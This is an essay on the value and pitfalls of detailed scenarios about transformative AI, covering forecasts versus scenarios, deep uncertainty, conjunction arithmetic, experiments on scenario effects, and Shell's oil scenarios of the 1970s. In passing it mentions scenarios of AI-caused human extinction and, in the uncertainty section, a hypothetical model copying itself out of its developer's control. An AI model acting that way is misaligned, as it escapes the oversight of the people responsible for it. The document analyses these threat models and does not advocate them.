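# When detailed scenarios of transformative AI help decisions and when they mislead

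## Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Governments, armies and companies have written scenarios for decades to prepare for wars, oil shocks and epidemics. In the 2020s, a growing number of writers have produced them about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some are a page long and give no dates, while detailed scenarios include dates, actors, quantities and a chain of causes. Some officials and investors act on these accounts, so it matters when they improve decisions and when they make them worse.

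People easily confuse a scenario with a forecast or a plan. A forecast gives the likelihood of a defined event or value, such as "a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday". Anyone can score a forecaster afterwards, since events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Some scenarios come with a probability, but most don't, and a single story without one is hard to score. Participants in a *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* wrote five-stage stories running from the present to superintelligence. The workshop's write-up notes that a scenario can contain forecasts that someone can later check, though the story as a whole is harder to settle. A plan is a set of actions that somebody intends to take, and it may rest on a forecast or be tested against a scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and puts their likelihoods outside its scope.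 A department that budgeted for the most dramatic of the five because "the government expects it" would be treating a scenario as a forecast.

### Four uses of a scenario

The most ambitious use of scenarios is prediction. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on, aiming for the most plausible trajectory he could produce at that level of detail. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a story in dated steps about a race to superhuman AI. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls that story "a descriptive forecast".

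Other writers want to widen the range of futures people consider. The Government Office for Science chose its five futures for contrast, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a collection of short invented histories, similarly aimed to fill out the space of possible futures and to check that abstract views about AI have at least one believable concrete version. A scenario with a 5% probability can serve this purpose well, but a set of five scenarios would fail at it if they all resembled what the reader already expected.

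A stress test checks how a plan would perform if a given scenario came true. The AI Futures Project wants people who propose AI policies to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. Its own staff tried this on a plan in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. They found that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they revised an earlier chapter to include a crash programme to build it. Having to put events in order produced this improvement. The group considers passing such a test a minimum, and compares the exercise to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which is not enough on its own to win the contract.

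Detailed scenarios are also used to persuade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story in which AI causes human extinction. On the book's website, under the heading *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the danger feels more real to some readers when they vividly imagine one path to it. They expect the true future to be full of odd contingent details that would seem implausible in a story, so they call theirs "more plausible, and thus less realistic". The qualities that make a story convincing, such as a smooth chain of causes and a familiar setting, differ from those that make it likely.

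One text can serve several of these purposes, and readers may use it for a different one than the author intended. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* review recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the scenario relies on narrative technique where it should offer evidence, and that the story was chosen to make one particular nightmare vivid. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this criticism. It is hard to write "then, with 38% probability" in a story, so readers cannot tell the confident parts from the guesses, or the details that matter to the conclusion from the decoration.

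### Whether AI is a case of deep uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, gives the generally used definition of deep uncertainty. It exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces in a system relate, the probabilities of the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. A roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone at the table accepts the same odds.

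Transformative AI probably meets the first condition for deep uncertainty, because people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would improve. In *AI 2027*, copies of one model produce training data day and night for an ever more capable system. Marcus, writing in 2025, accepted that this works in mathematics, where a program can generate problems and check the answers, but doubted that it would work for questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go, because nobody can verify the data. Averaging the two sides' probabilities would produce a number that neither side's model supports.

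Transformative AI also has no close precedent. Past waves of automation displaced workers who then found new kinds of jobs, and governments helped with retraining. The AI Futures Project points out that general, human-level AI could also do the new jobs, in which case the historical record is a poor guide. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators share a standard vocabulary for classifying accidents. Harms from AI cut across categories. A cyberattack might disable biosafety controls in a laboratory, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving officials unsure how serious the event is.

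AI also changes quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that leading models can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures showing that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Earlier safety regimes developed over decades through learning by doing, which Mengesha thinks is undesirable or infeasible for AI because of growing severity and shrinking response times.

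*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends rules that would work across several possible AI trajectories to 2030, since there is no agreement on which to expect. Robert Lempert, who developed much of RAND's work in this area, goes further in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), arguing that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions. Mengesha describes two ways this happens: either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing gets done, or they do agree and the plan fails when the future departs from those assumptions.

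The METR figures are also the best argument against the label "deep uncertainty". When a quantity is measured every few months, forecasters can extrapolate it, put probabilities on its next value and be scored on their accuracy. Inference Magazine calls Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 "shockingly accurate". One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence, since many people made predictions in 2021, but it counts against the view that nobody can foresee anything about AI's development. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, defends that view, arguing that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions. Yet even the Government Office for Science, which speaks of deep uncertainty, lists among its findings, without qualification, that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

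Much of this dispute goes away if "deep uncertainty" describes individual questions rather than whole subjects. The length of task that models will be able to complete next spring is an ordinary forecasting problem. Whether that ability will lead to mass unemployment by 2030, or how Beijing would respond to an American lead, depends on disputed mechanisms and human choices, and the METR trend does not settle either question. The Government Office for Science itself warns that the benchmark does not imply equal autonomy in the wider world. But a planner who declares everything deeply uncertain ignores the trend, and ends up giving "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" equal attention whatever the measurements show.

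Researchers have developed two methods for the remaining questions. One is robust decision making (RDM), which RAND uses in fields such as water planning. It tests strategies against very many simulated futures, finds where each strategy fails, and revises the strategies to fail less. RDM favours a strategy that does acceptably well across many futures over one that does best in a single expected future. This norm is called robust satisficing, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines its philosophical basis.

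Adaptive pathways are plans made of sequences of actions, with rules for when to switch from one to the next. Planners watch some quantity, called the signpost, and start a prepared action when it reaches a set value, called the trigger. The trigger has to come early enough to cover the lead time between deciding on the action and its taking effect.

### The arithmetic of detail

Every step added to a story is another chance for it to be wrong. The probability that a whole chain of events happens is the product of the conditional probabilities:

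P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. Each step would need to be about 93% likely for the complete story to be as likely as not. Readers tend to overlook this drop in probability, and psychologists have shown that added detail can make a story seem more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

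Marcus applied this arithmetic to *AI 2027*. If the story needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, the probability of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus called the 5% generous and assumed independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. In *AI 2027* each AI system helps to build the next, so success at one step makes the following step likelier. If the first step stays at 5% and each of the other seven has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the probability is about 1%, more than 200 million times larger. That is still low, but it is no longer "indistinguishable from zero", as Marcus put it.

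An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls this the *Multiple stage fallacy* and illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. Passing four stages is evidence that a candidate is more likely to pass the rest, and Silver's percentages for the later stages did not account for this. According to the entry, a low initial estimate may still have been reasonable.

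Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same complaint about a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The reviewer named five points at which catastrophe might be averted and put the chances of averting it at 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. Multiplying the chances of failure at each point (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Harms, following Yudkowsky, sees three ways for such a calculation to mislead. People don't update enough on the earlier stages, they leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they choose middling percentages, so that the number of stages largely determines the result. Multiplying across many stages can also make disaster look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance of disaster over the whole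 period is 63%. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and answered that the estimates were explicitly conditional, and that people who never multiply make the opposite mistake. Both sides have a point, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid but the result depends on the estimates used.

Defenders of detailed scenarios have a more basic reply. Any future described in enough detail is improbable, including the one that will actually happen, so low probability alone cannot count against a story. What matters is whether its conclusion survives when the details change. Call the story S and its conclusion C. Then:

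P(C) = P(C given S) × P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S)

Suppose the story has an 11% chance of being true and always leads to the conclusion. If the conclusion also holds in 70% of the futures where the story is false, its overall probability is about 73%. If it holds in only 10% of them, its overall probability is about 20%. The story's probability is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the futures it doesn't describe.

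That is a good answer to Marcus's multiplication, but it gives the defenders a harder task, because one story cannot show what happens in the others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but that they had no room for them and that their case rests on the arguments elsewhere in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website sketches three other openings, including one in which progress stalls for years before an algorithmic breakthrough. A reader who doubts the general argument will also doubt that these openings lead to the same end.

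A scenario's conclusion may also hold even if its date is wrong. Marcus claims both that a missed step delays the whole timeline, perhaps by decades, and that it invalidates the story. Only the second claim is a reason to dismiss the danger, but the first can matter just as much to someone deciding what to build or buy this year.

### Accuracy and effect

Anyone judging a scenario exercise has two things to find out: whether the scenario was accurate, and whether anybody decided better because of it.

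Each part of a scenario's accuracy should be judged separately, because a scenario can get its dates wrong and its mechanism right, or describe the correct outcome for reasons that turn out to be false. If its authors gave probabilities, reviewers can score them. If they disclaimed prediction, as the Government Office for Science does, missing an event is not a failure by their own standard. But a set of scenarios that all miss what happened has failed to widen readers' view of what could happen.

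A scenario's effect is the difference between what people decided and what they would have decided without it. Nobody observes that alternative, so the evidence is indirect: a plan as it stood before and after an exercise, participants' testimony, or a similar organisation that had no scenario. One useful measure is regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done. Readership is weak evidence. Marcus notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*, but this is not evidence that it affected any decision. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. That is better evidence, but it shows use rather than effect, since a department can hold a workshop without changing its plans.

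A scenario can be useful even if it doesn't come true. The British scenarios deliberately leave out any action by the UK government, so if ministers read them and prevent a harm, the scenarios become less accurate because they worked. Marcus argues that stories of imminent superhuman AI help AI companies raise money and feed the fears of hawks in Washington and Beijing, speeding up the race that their authors want to slow. If he is right, these stories do harm whether or not they come true.

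## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

A scenario can affect a decision only by changing what somebody believes or prefers. Since the early 1980s, researchers have measured such changes by asking people for probabilities, recommendations or choices, with and without a scenario. The results seem contradictory because they vary with whether people read one story or imagine many, and whether they judge what is likely or choose what to do.

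### One added cause

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability cannot be higher, because both events can happen only if the suspension does. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

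This is the conjunction fallacy, and it also appeared in judgements about natural disasters. In a study of 245 students in British Columbia, those asked for the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people gave an average of 2.2%, while those asked about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave an average of 3.1%.

The causal link between events, which a detailed scenario supplies at every step, seems to matter more than the extra detail. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, 29% made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this high probability raises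 their estimate of both happening together.

The Istanbul result shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. If the forecasters who saw no story had overlooked Poland, their 0.14% may have been too low, and the story corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way to judge probability, partly because a story follows a single route. A plan's success makes a better story than its failure because success requires a sequence of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely.

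They also built their problems to produce the error, so the figures don't show how common it is elsewhere. When a version of the heart attack problem asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error, but only 25% did when it asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Possible futures are harder to count than surveyed men, so asking for counts may help less with scenarios.

### Imagining many futures

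Asking the same person about every possible outcome is a stricter test, because their probabilities should add up to 100%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions for almost twenty years, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported what happened when some of them worked through scenarios. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%. They then divided these outcomes into branches, combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and gave each branch a probability. These probabilities added up to 158% on average.

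The largest error came from experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, whom Tetlock calls "foxes". Their probabilities added up to 209%, though in the rest of the study they forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. Scoffing at the odder possibilities had protected hedgehogs. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that the inflation grew as scenarios became more detailed, and was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

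That last pattern makes the error hard to repair. For example, a hypothetical expert might give Canada a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of holding together. After thinking through four routes to a break-up, the expert gives each route 20%, for a total of 80%, and puts the chance of holding together at 78%. These figures add up to 158%. Scaling them back to 100% makes them coherent but leaves a 51% chance of a break-up, about 21 percentage points higher than the original forecast, without any new evidence. Collins reports that Tetlock's foxes similarly tended not to return to their starting point after adjusting their probabilities to add up to 100%, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

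The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would make forecasts less accurate. Quebec's voters rejected separation in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if they had voted the other way, the same exercise would have seemed to improve accuracy. According to Econlib, the exercises on Canada and on Japan's economy raised estimates for events that didn't happen. But two subjects are too few to establish a general rule, and LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

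Tetlock later took part in a much larger experiment, with a more favourable result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

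Over the first year's 85 questions, both kinds of training modestly improved forecasting accuracy, probability training more than scenario training. The researchers used the Brier score, which measures squared error from 0 (perfect) to 2 (confidently wrong). Among people working alone on questions that stayed open for at least a month, the average first-week score was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no difference.

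The two sets of results are compatible because the volunteers had learned to avoid the error that Tetlock's experts made. But the experiment's scenario training always included the warnings, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from imagining futures and how much from being careful with the sums. Studying how often similar things had happened before was the better use of 45 minutes for anyone who wanted an accurate forecast.

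The effect may also depend on which future people imagine. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that some hypothetical events, such as Iran getting a nuclear weapon before 2022, increased experts' edge in forecasting, while others, such as a nuclear war before 2022, removed it.

### Confidence, and a test on working experts

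Scenario consultants often say that their method cures overconfidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, describe two early experiments on students that produced conflicting evidence on this claim. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares, and to give a range around each one. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for fifty-year forecasts of figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group did.

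Phadnis and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway, and they knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did. The experiments also measured confidence differently. Schoemaker used the width of a range, while the other experiment used how far people trusted a single number. A scenario could plausibly make someone accept a wider range of outcomes and still feel surer of their best guess.

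Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The agencies invited freight company owners, transport executives and government planners for their knowledge of the region. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, balancing the types of employer in each group.

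In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario. Every member divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios, heard the other groups' reasoning and answered a third time.

At a state transport department considering 16 investments, the researchers compared 343 pairs of answers from before and after the whole workshop. Experts had changed their answer in 55% of the pairs. At an ocean port considering 15 investments, they had changed it in 70% of 285 pairs. Confidence barely changed at either site. On a scale where 1 means certainty, the port's experts averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after, while the department's experts called themselves "highly certain" 158 times before and 157 times after. The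 share of the department's recommendations that favoured investing fell from 80% to 73%.

Some of these changes may be noise. People who answer the same question twice, days apart, often give different answers. The port's questionnaire would also register more small changes than the state department's, because it had seven levels of confidence rather than four. The usual check is a control group that answers twice without attending a workshop, but the researchers couldn't have one because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited.

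The direction of the changes is harder to dismiss as noise. When the port's experts changed their minds about an investment after the morning session, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful, compared with 47% across all changed answers. If the group had found it wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. The experts were assigned scenarios at random, so they had not simply chosen futures that suited their opinions. But they may have been following their colleagues as much as the scenario, because the group's vote determined which investments counted as "useful" or "wasteful".

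At the port, experts changed only 37% of the answers they had initially called certain, compared with 71% of all answers after the morning session. The scale partly explains this difference, since someone already certain that an investment is right cannot become more favourable.

By lunchtime, these experts' advice had moved towards whichever scenario they had been given, and they had not yet heard the case for the others. A minister who reads only one vivid account of superhuman AI is in roughly the same position.

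### Choosing a strategy

In the third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure without specifying projects. The share of their 351 recommendations that favoured the least flexible strategy fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The statistical test treated the answers as independent although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

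An experiment on fisheries supports the same conclusion. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a management strategy that had to meet several goals under great uncertainty. Some used a computer tool that presented the future as scenarios, and others used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which performed well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

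Whether they chose better depends on how likely the worst cases are. Suppose that one fishing policy earns 100 in good conditions and nothing if the stock collapses, and a cautious policy earns 80 either way. The first policy earns more on average if the chance of collapse is below 20%. It averages 90 if the chance is 10%, and 70 if the chance is 30%. If experts agree that the chance is 10%, a scenario that makes people dwell on collapse lowers their expected earnings if it leads them to choose the cautious policy. If nobody can say whether the chance is 5% or 40%, the cautious policy has a stronger case, because it can earn at most 20 less than the alternative, while the first policy can earn 80 less. Tetlock's exercise and this one may therefore involve the same mental habit of giving more weight to vivid, unlikely futures, which makes forecasts worse but can be a sensible way to insure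 against large losses.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenarios produced by scenario discovery, a statistical search through simulated futures for the conditions under which a strategy fails. A water plan, for example, might fail when demand is high relative to rainfall, which is simpler to express as one combined measure than as separate limits on each. In two experiments, users preferred such combined measures for their accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the quantities combined were similar in kind. In interviews, experts said that scenarios written in words were easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover, while computer-derived ones were more informative for weighing and choosing between trade-offs. The study recorded users' opinions of the scenarios and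 did not measure whether they made better choices with them.

Self-reports have produced the most dramatic results, but some of the least reliable. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) surveyed 170 people before and after they took part in scenario planning. On a five-point scale, their average score for "rational" decision-making fell from 3.78 to 2.71, and their average for "intuitive" decision-making rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Both scores stayed almost constant among 44 people who did not take part. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups' scores for rational decision-making already differed at the start. The "rational" scale includes statements such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way". A few workshops seem unlikely to have overturned habits like that. It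 is more likely that participants had picked up what their hosts valued and answered accordingly. Bodin and colleagues present the shift as a gain in creativity, but an organisation that relies on systematic decisions, such as a finance ministry, might not want it.

### Decisions with high stakes

There is less evidence on whether scenarios improve results than on whether they change judgement. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios, and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about their benefits. Lempert, whose own methods rely on scenarios, wrote the review with other staff at RAND and its European branch, so it is unlikely to reflect hostility to the technique. The review identified only one empirical study of whether scenarios improve an organisation's performance. That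 study linked their use to higher profits and returns on capital in British water supply and IT consulting. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, because successful firms may have more time and money for scenarios.

Scenarios may also leave out the surprises that are supposed to justify them. The European Environment Agency describes an analysis of 22 scenario studies. Half included a discontinuity, meaning a sharp break with existing trends, but none of those that relied on computer models did. The agency also cites research in which managers rejected scenarios that identified threats they had no practical way to counter. Readers of scenarios that end in human extinction may likewise dismiss the danger if they see no way to respond.

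None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, and nobody in them faced consequences for being wrong. The transport experts knew that agencies would consider their advice, but they were not accountable for it. They also used scenarios only once, whereas some companies use them continually, and the researchers did not test how long the effects lasted. A cabinet considering a pause in AI development would face lobbying, rival governments and the risk of blame, any of which could outweigh a shift in judgement of the size these studies measured.

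Better experiments could fill some of these gaps, but the more basic problem of telling whether a scenario helped a real decision would remain. The forecasters in the tournament answered dozens of questions, most of which had a clear answer within months. But a government decides only once how to respond to a particular AI system, and a good result might have happened without the scenario.

The experiments may also understate what scenarios can do, because participants who were asked to make a choice were always given the options. The agencies listed the investments, and the fisheries tool supplied the strategies. None of these studies measured how often writing a scenario reveals a missing option, as it did with the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause.

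## Shell's oil scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s

The most famous claim that scenarios improved a real decision concerns Royal Dutch/Shell and the 1973 oil crisis. That October, Arab producers imposed an embargo over Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. According to Shell's anniversary history of its scenarios, the company had already imagined such a shock and so responded faster than its competitors. The story made Shell's method the standard one. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed used Shell's process or a derivative.

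### From forecasts to contrasting worlds

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that forecast its business six years ahead, on the assumption that the future would be much like the present. That year it also assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran, to think about the future. Early long-term studies concluded that oil could not keep expanding as it had, and that market power would shift from buyers to sellers. Pierre Wack, head of planning at Shell's French company, joined Newland in London in 1971. Both had learned from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had started advising companies.

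Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes two false starts. In France, he built four scenarios by combining two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would loosen its restrictions on foreign oil companies. Managers learned nothing new from them. Four global scenarios in 1971 had the same fault. One continued the old forecasts, one tripled producing countries' tax, one halved economic growth, and one moved demand from oil to coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers found them reasonable but did not know what to do with them.

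Wack's solution was to look for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that the water will reach the foot of the Himalayas within two days and Benares several days later.

To find such elements in the oil market, the planners asked how much oil each producing country had and how much income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but more revenue than it could use, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon begin to fall, which gave it a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Indonesia needed all the income it could get but had too little oil. The planners found no country with both the reserves and the motive to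 meet the growth in demand that Western companies were forecasting.

In September 1972 Shell's planners presented top managers with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil ran short around 1975, when the oil companies were due to renegotiate their main agreement with the producing countries. Its three versions differed in whether private enterprise dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. In the B family, enough oil somehow remained available. Wack included the B scenarios mainly to show managers how much they were taking for granted.

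The most effective was the "three-miracles" scenario. It required oil companies to find enormous reserves in every promising region at once. Producing countries also had to pump as much as their customers wanted and leave the proceeds in the bank, where inflation would erode them. Finally, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to replace the lost oil. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of yielding the necessary oil. Even with only three regions and independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would be under 3%. Detailed scenarios are usually less likely because each added condition lowers their probability, but here the same reasoning showed that the official forecast was unlikely. Managers had regarded steady growth as the safe assumption, and the scenario listed the conditions it depended on.

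They listened with interest, but Wack found over the following months that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He decided that a well-argued document was not enough and that he had to change how managers pictured their business. For 1973 his team dropped the B family and treated a disruption as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which it arrived five or fifteen years late, roughly the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. These let Shell estimate how much it would regret preparing for a shock that didn't come. The planners also tailored their message, telling exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that they were about to become a low-growth industry.

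### What the scenario books predicted

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a less flattering account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), drawing on the books that the planners circulated inside the company. A paper from January 1971 included no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. The highest price in any scenario in the January 1973 book was $6.15, in the one called "Energy Crisis". Within a year oil cost about $11, nearly 80% more.

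*The man who saw the future*, a popular profile of Wack in strategy+business, says the planners warned in 1972 and early 1973 of a price as high as $10. Some people at Shell may well have discussed such a figure. Jefferson, who then worked elsewhere, remembers telling Sir David Barran, chairman of Shell's British parent company, that his guess was $10 to $12. But this was one economist's opinion, and the highest price in the scenario book, which was published later, was still only $6.15. Jefferson's testimony is also stronger where he cites the scenario books by page than where he recalls who foresaw what, because those stories rely on memory and usually show that he was right.

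Shell's 1972 scenarios were more accurate about why oil prices would rise than about how high they would go. Demand had outgrown spare capacity, and producing countries had good reasons to restrict output. The scenarios put the shock about two years too late, though Wack admits that his team did not know when it would come or how far prices would rise.

Accounts conflict on how well Shell understood the consequences of an oil shock. Wack writes that his team simulated a shock before, during and after an ordinary downturn, and so prepared Shell for an unusually severe decline. Jefferson, however, arrived to find over-optimistic estimates of growth and inflation in circulation. His colleagues also worried that oil exporters would be unable to recycle their surplus income, but recycling caused no serious problems. In October 1974 the planners presented two long-term scenarios, a prosperous "New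 Belle Epoque" and a "World of Internal Contradictions" with slow growth. Wack and Newland took the first seriously, but most of their colleagues doubted it. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani report in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) that the years from 1976 to 1978 resembled the second.

Even the best-known image from the scenarios is hard to date. Wack says that the 1973 set compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, came up with "the Rapids" and that it first appeared in the October 1974 book. Cornelius and colleagues also place it in 1974, but the historian Jenny Andersson dates work on the Rapids scenarios to 1971 in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021). The date matters because the oil shock had already happened by October 1974, so an image introduced then could not have warned of it.

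### What Shell did differently

In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear company, attracted by a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The purchase is the clearest case of a large investment that people involved attribute to the scenarios. Jefferson traces it to the 1971 work in which coal and nuclear power gained ground on oil. Jimmy Davidson, who headed planning at the time, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. The Gulf General Atomics investment failed. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell out.

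The scenario was right that oil would become more expensive, which should have helped nuclear power, but it did little to show whether this reactor would be profitable. Jefferson says that some people had noticed the long construction times, safety concerns and grid connection problems as early as 1971. Shell's own planners concluded in 1978 that lead times ruled out any significant nuclear expansion in the next five years. If Shell had stress-tested the purchase against slow construction, it might have seen the danger before paying. Still, Shell expected to lose its oil concessions and had good reason to diversify, so the purchase may have been reasonable even though it failed.

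Diversification also had successes. Using Wack's papers and British government archives, Turnbull (2022) finds in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that Shell began to diversify in 1967, after Newland's first warnings. It invested in uranium enrichment, South African coal and the mining group Billiton. Turnbull argues that diversification also allowed spending on geophysics, which helped Shell and its partner Esso discover the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. If so, the credit belongs to Newland's early study, since the discovery came before Wack's presentation of September 1972.

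Shell's anniversary history makes a much larger claim for the 1973 scenarios, crediting them with billions of dollars in gains because Shell sold refineries and other installations or chose not to replace them. To check that figure, one would need to know which installations were involved and what Shell would have done with them without the scenarios. Rising oil prices and falling demand would have led any company to close some refineries.

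Refinery upgrading is an even weaker example. Upgraded plants convert more of each barrel into lighter, more valuable products, which matters more when crude oil is expensive. But Wack writes that Shell's companies had generally aimed for more conversion than their competitors even before the crisis. According to Wack, the change was that Shell left more of these decisions to its national companies, because the shock would affect each country differently, though Shell was already more decentralised than the other large oil companies.

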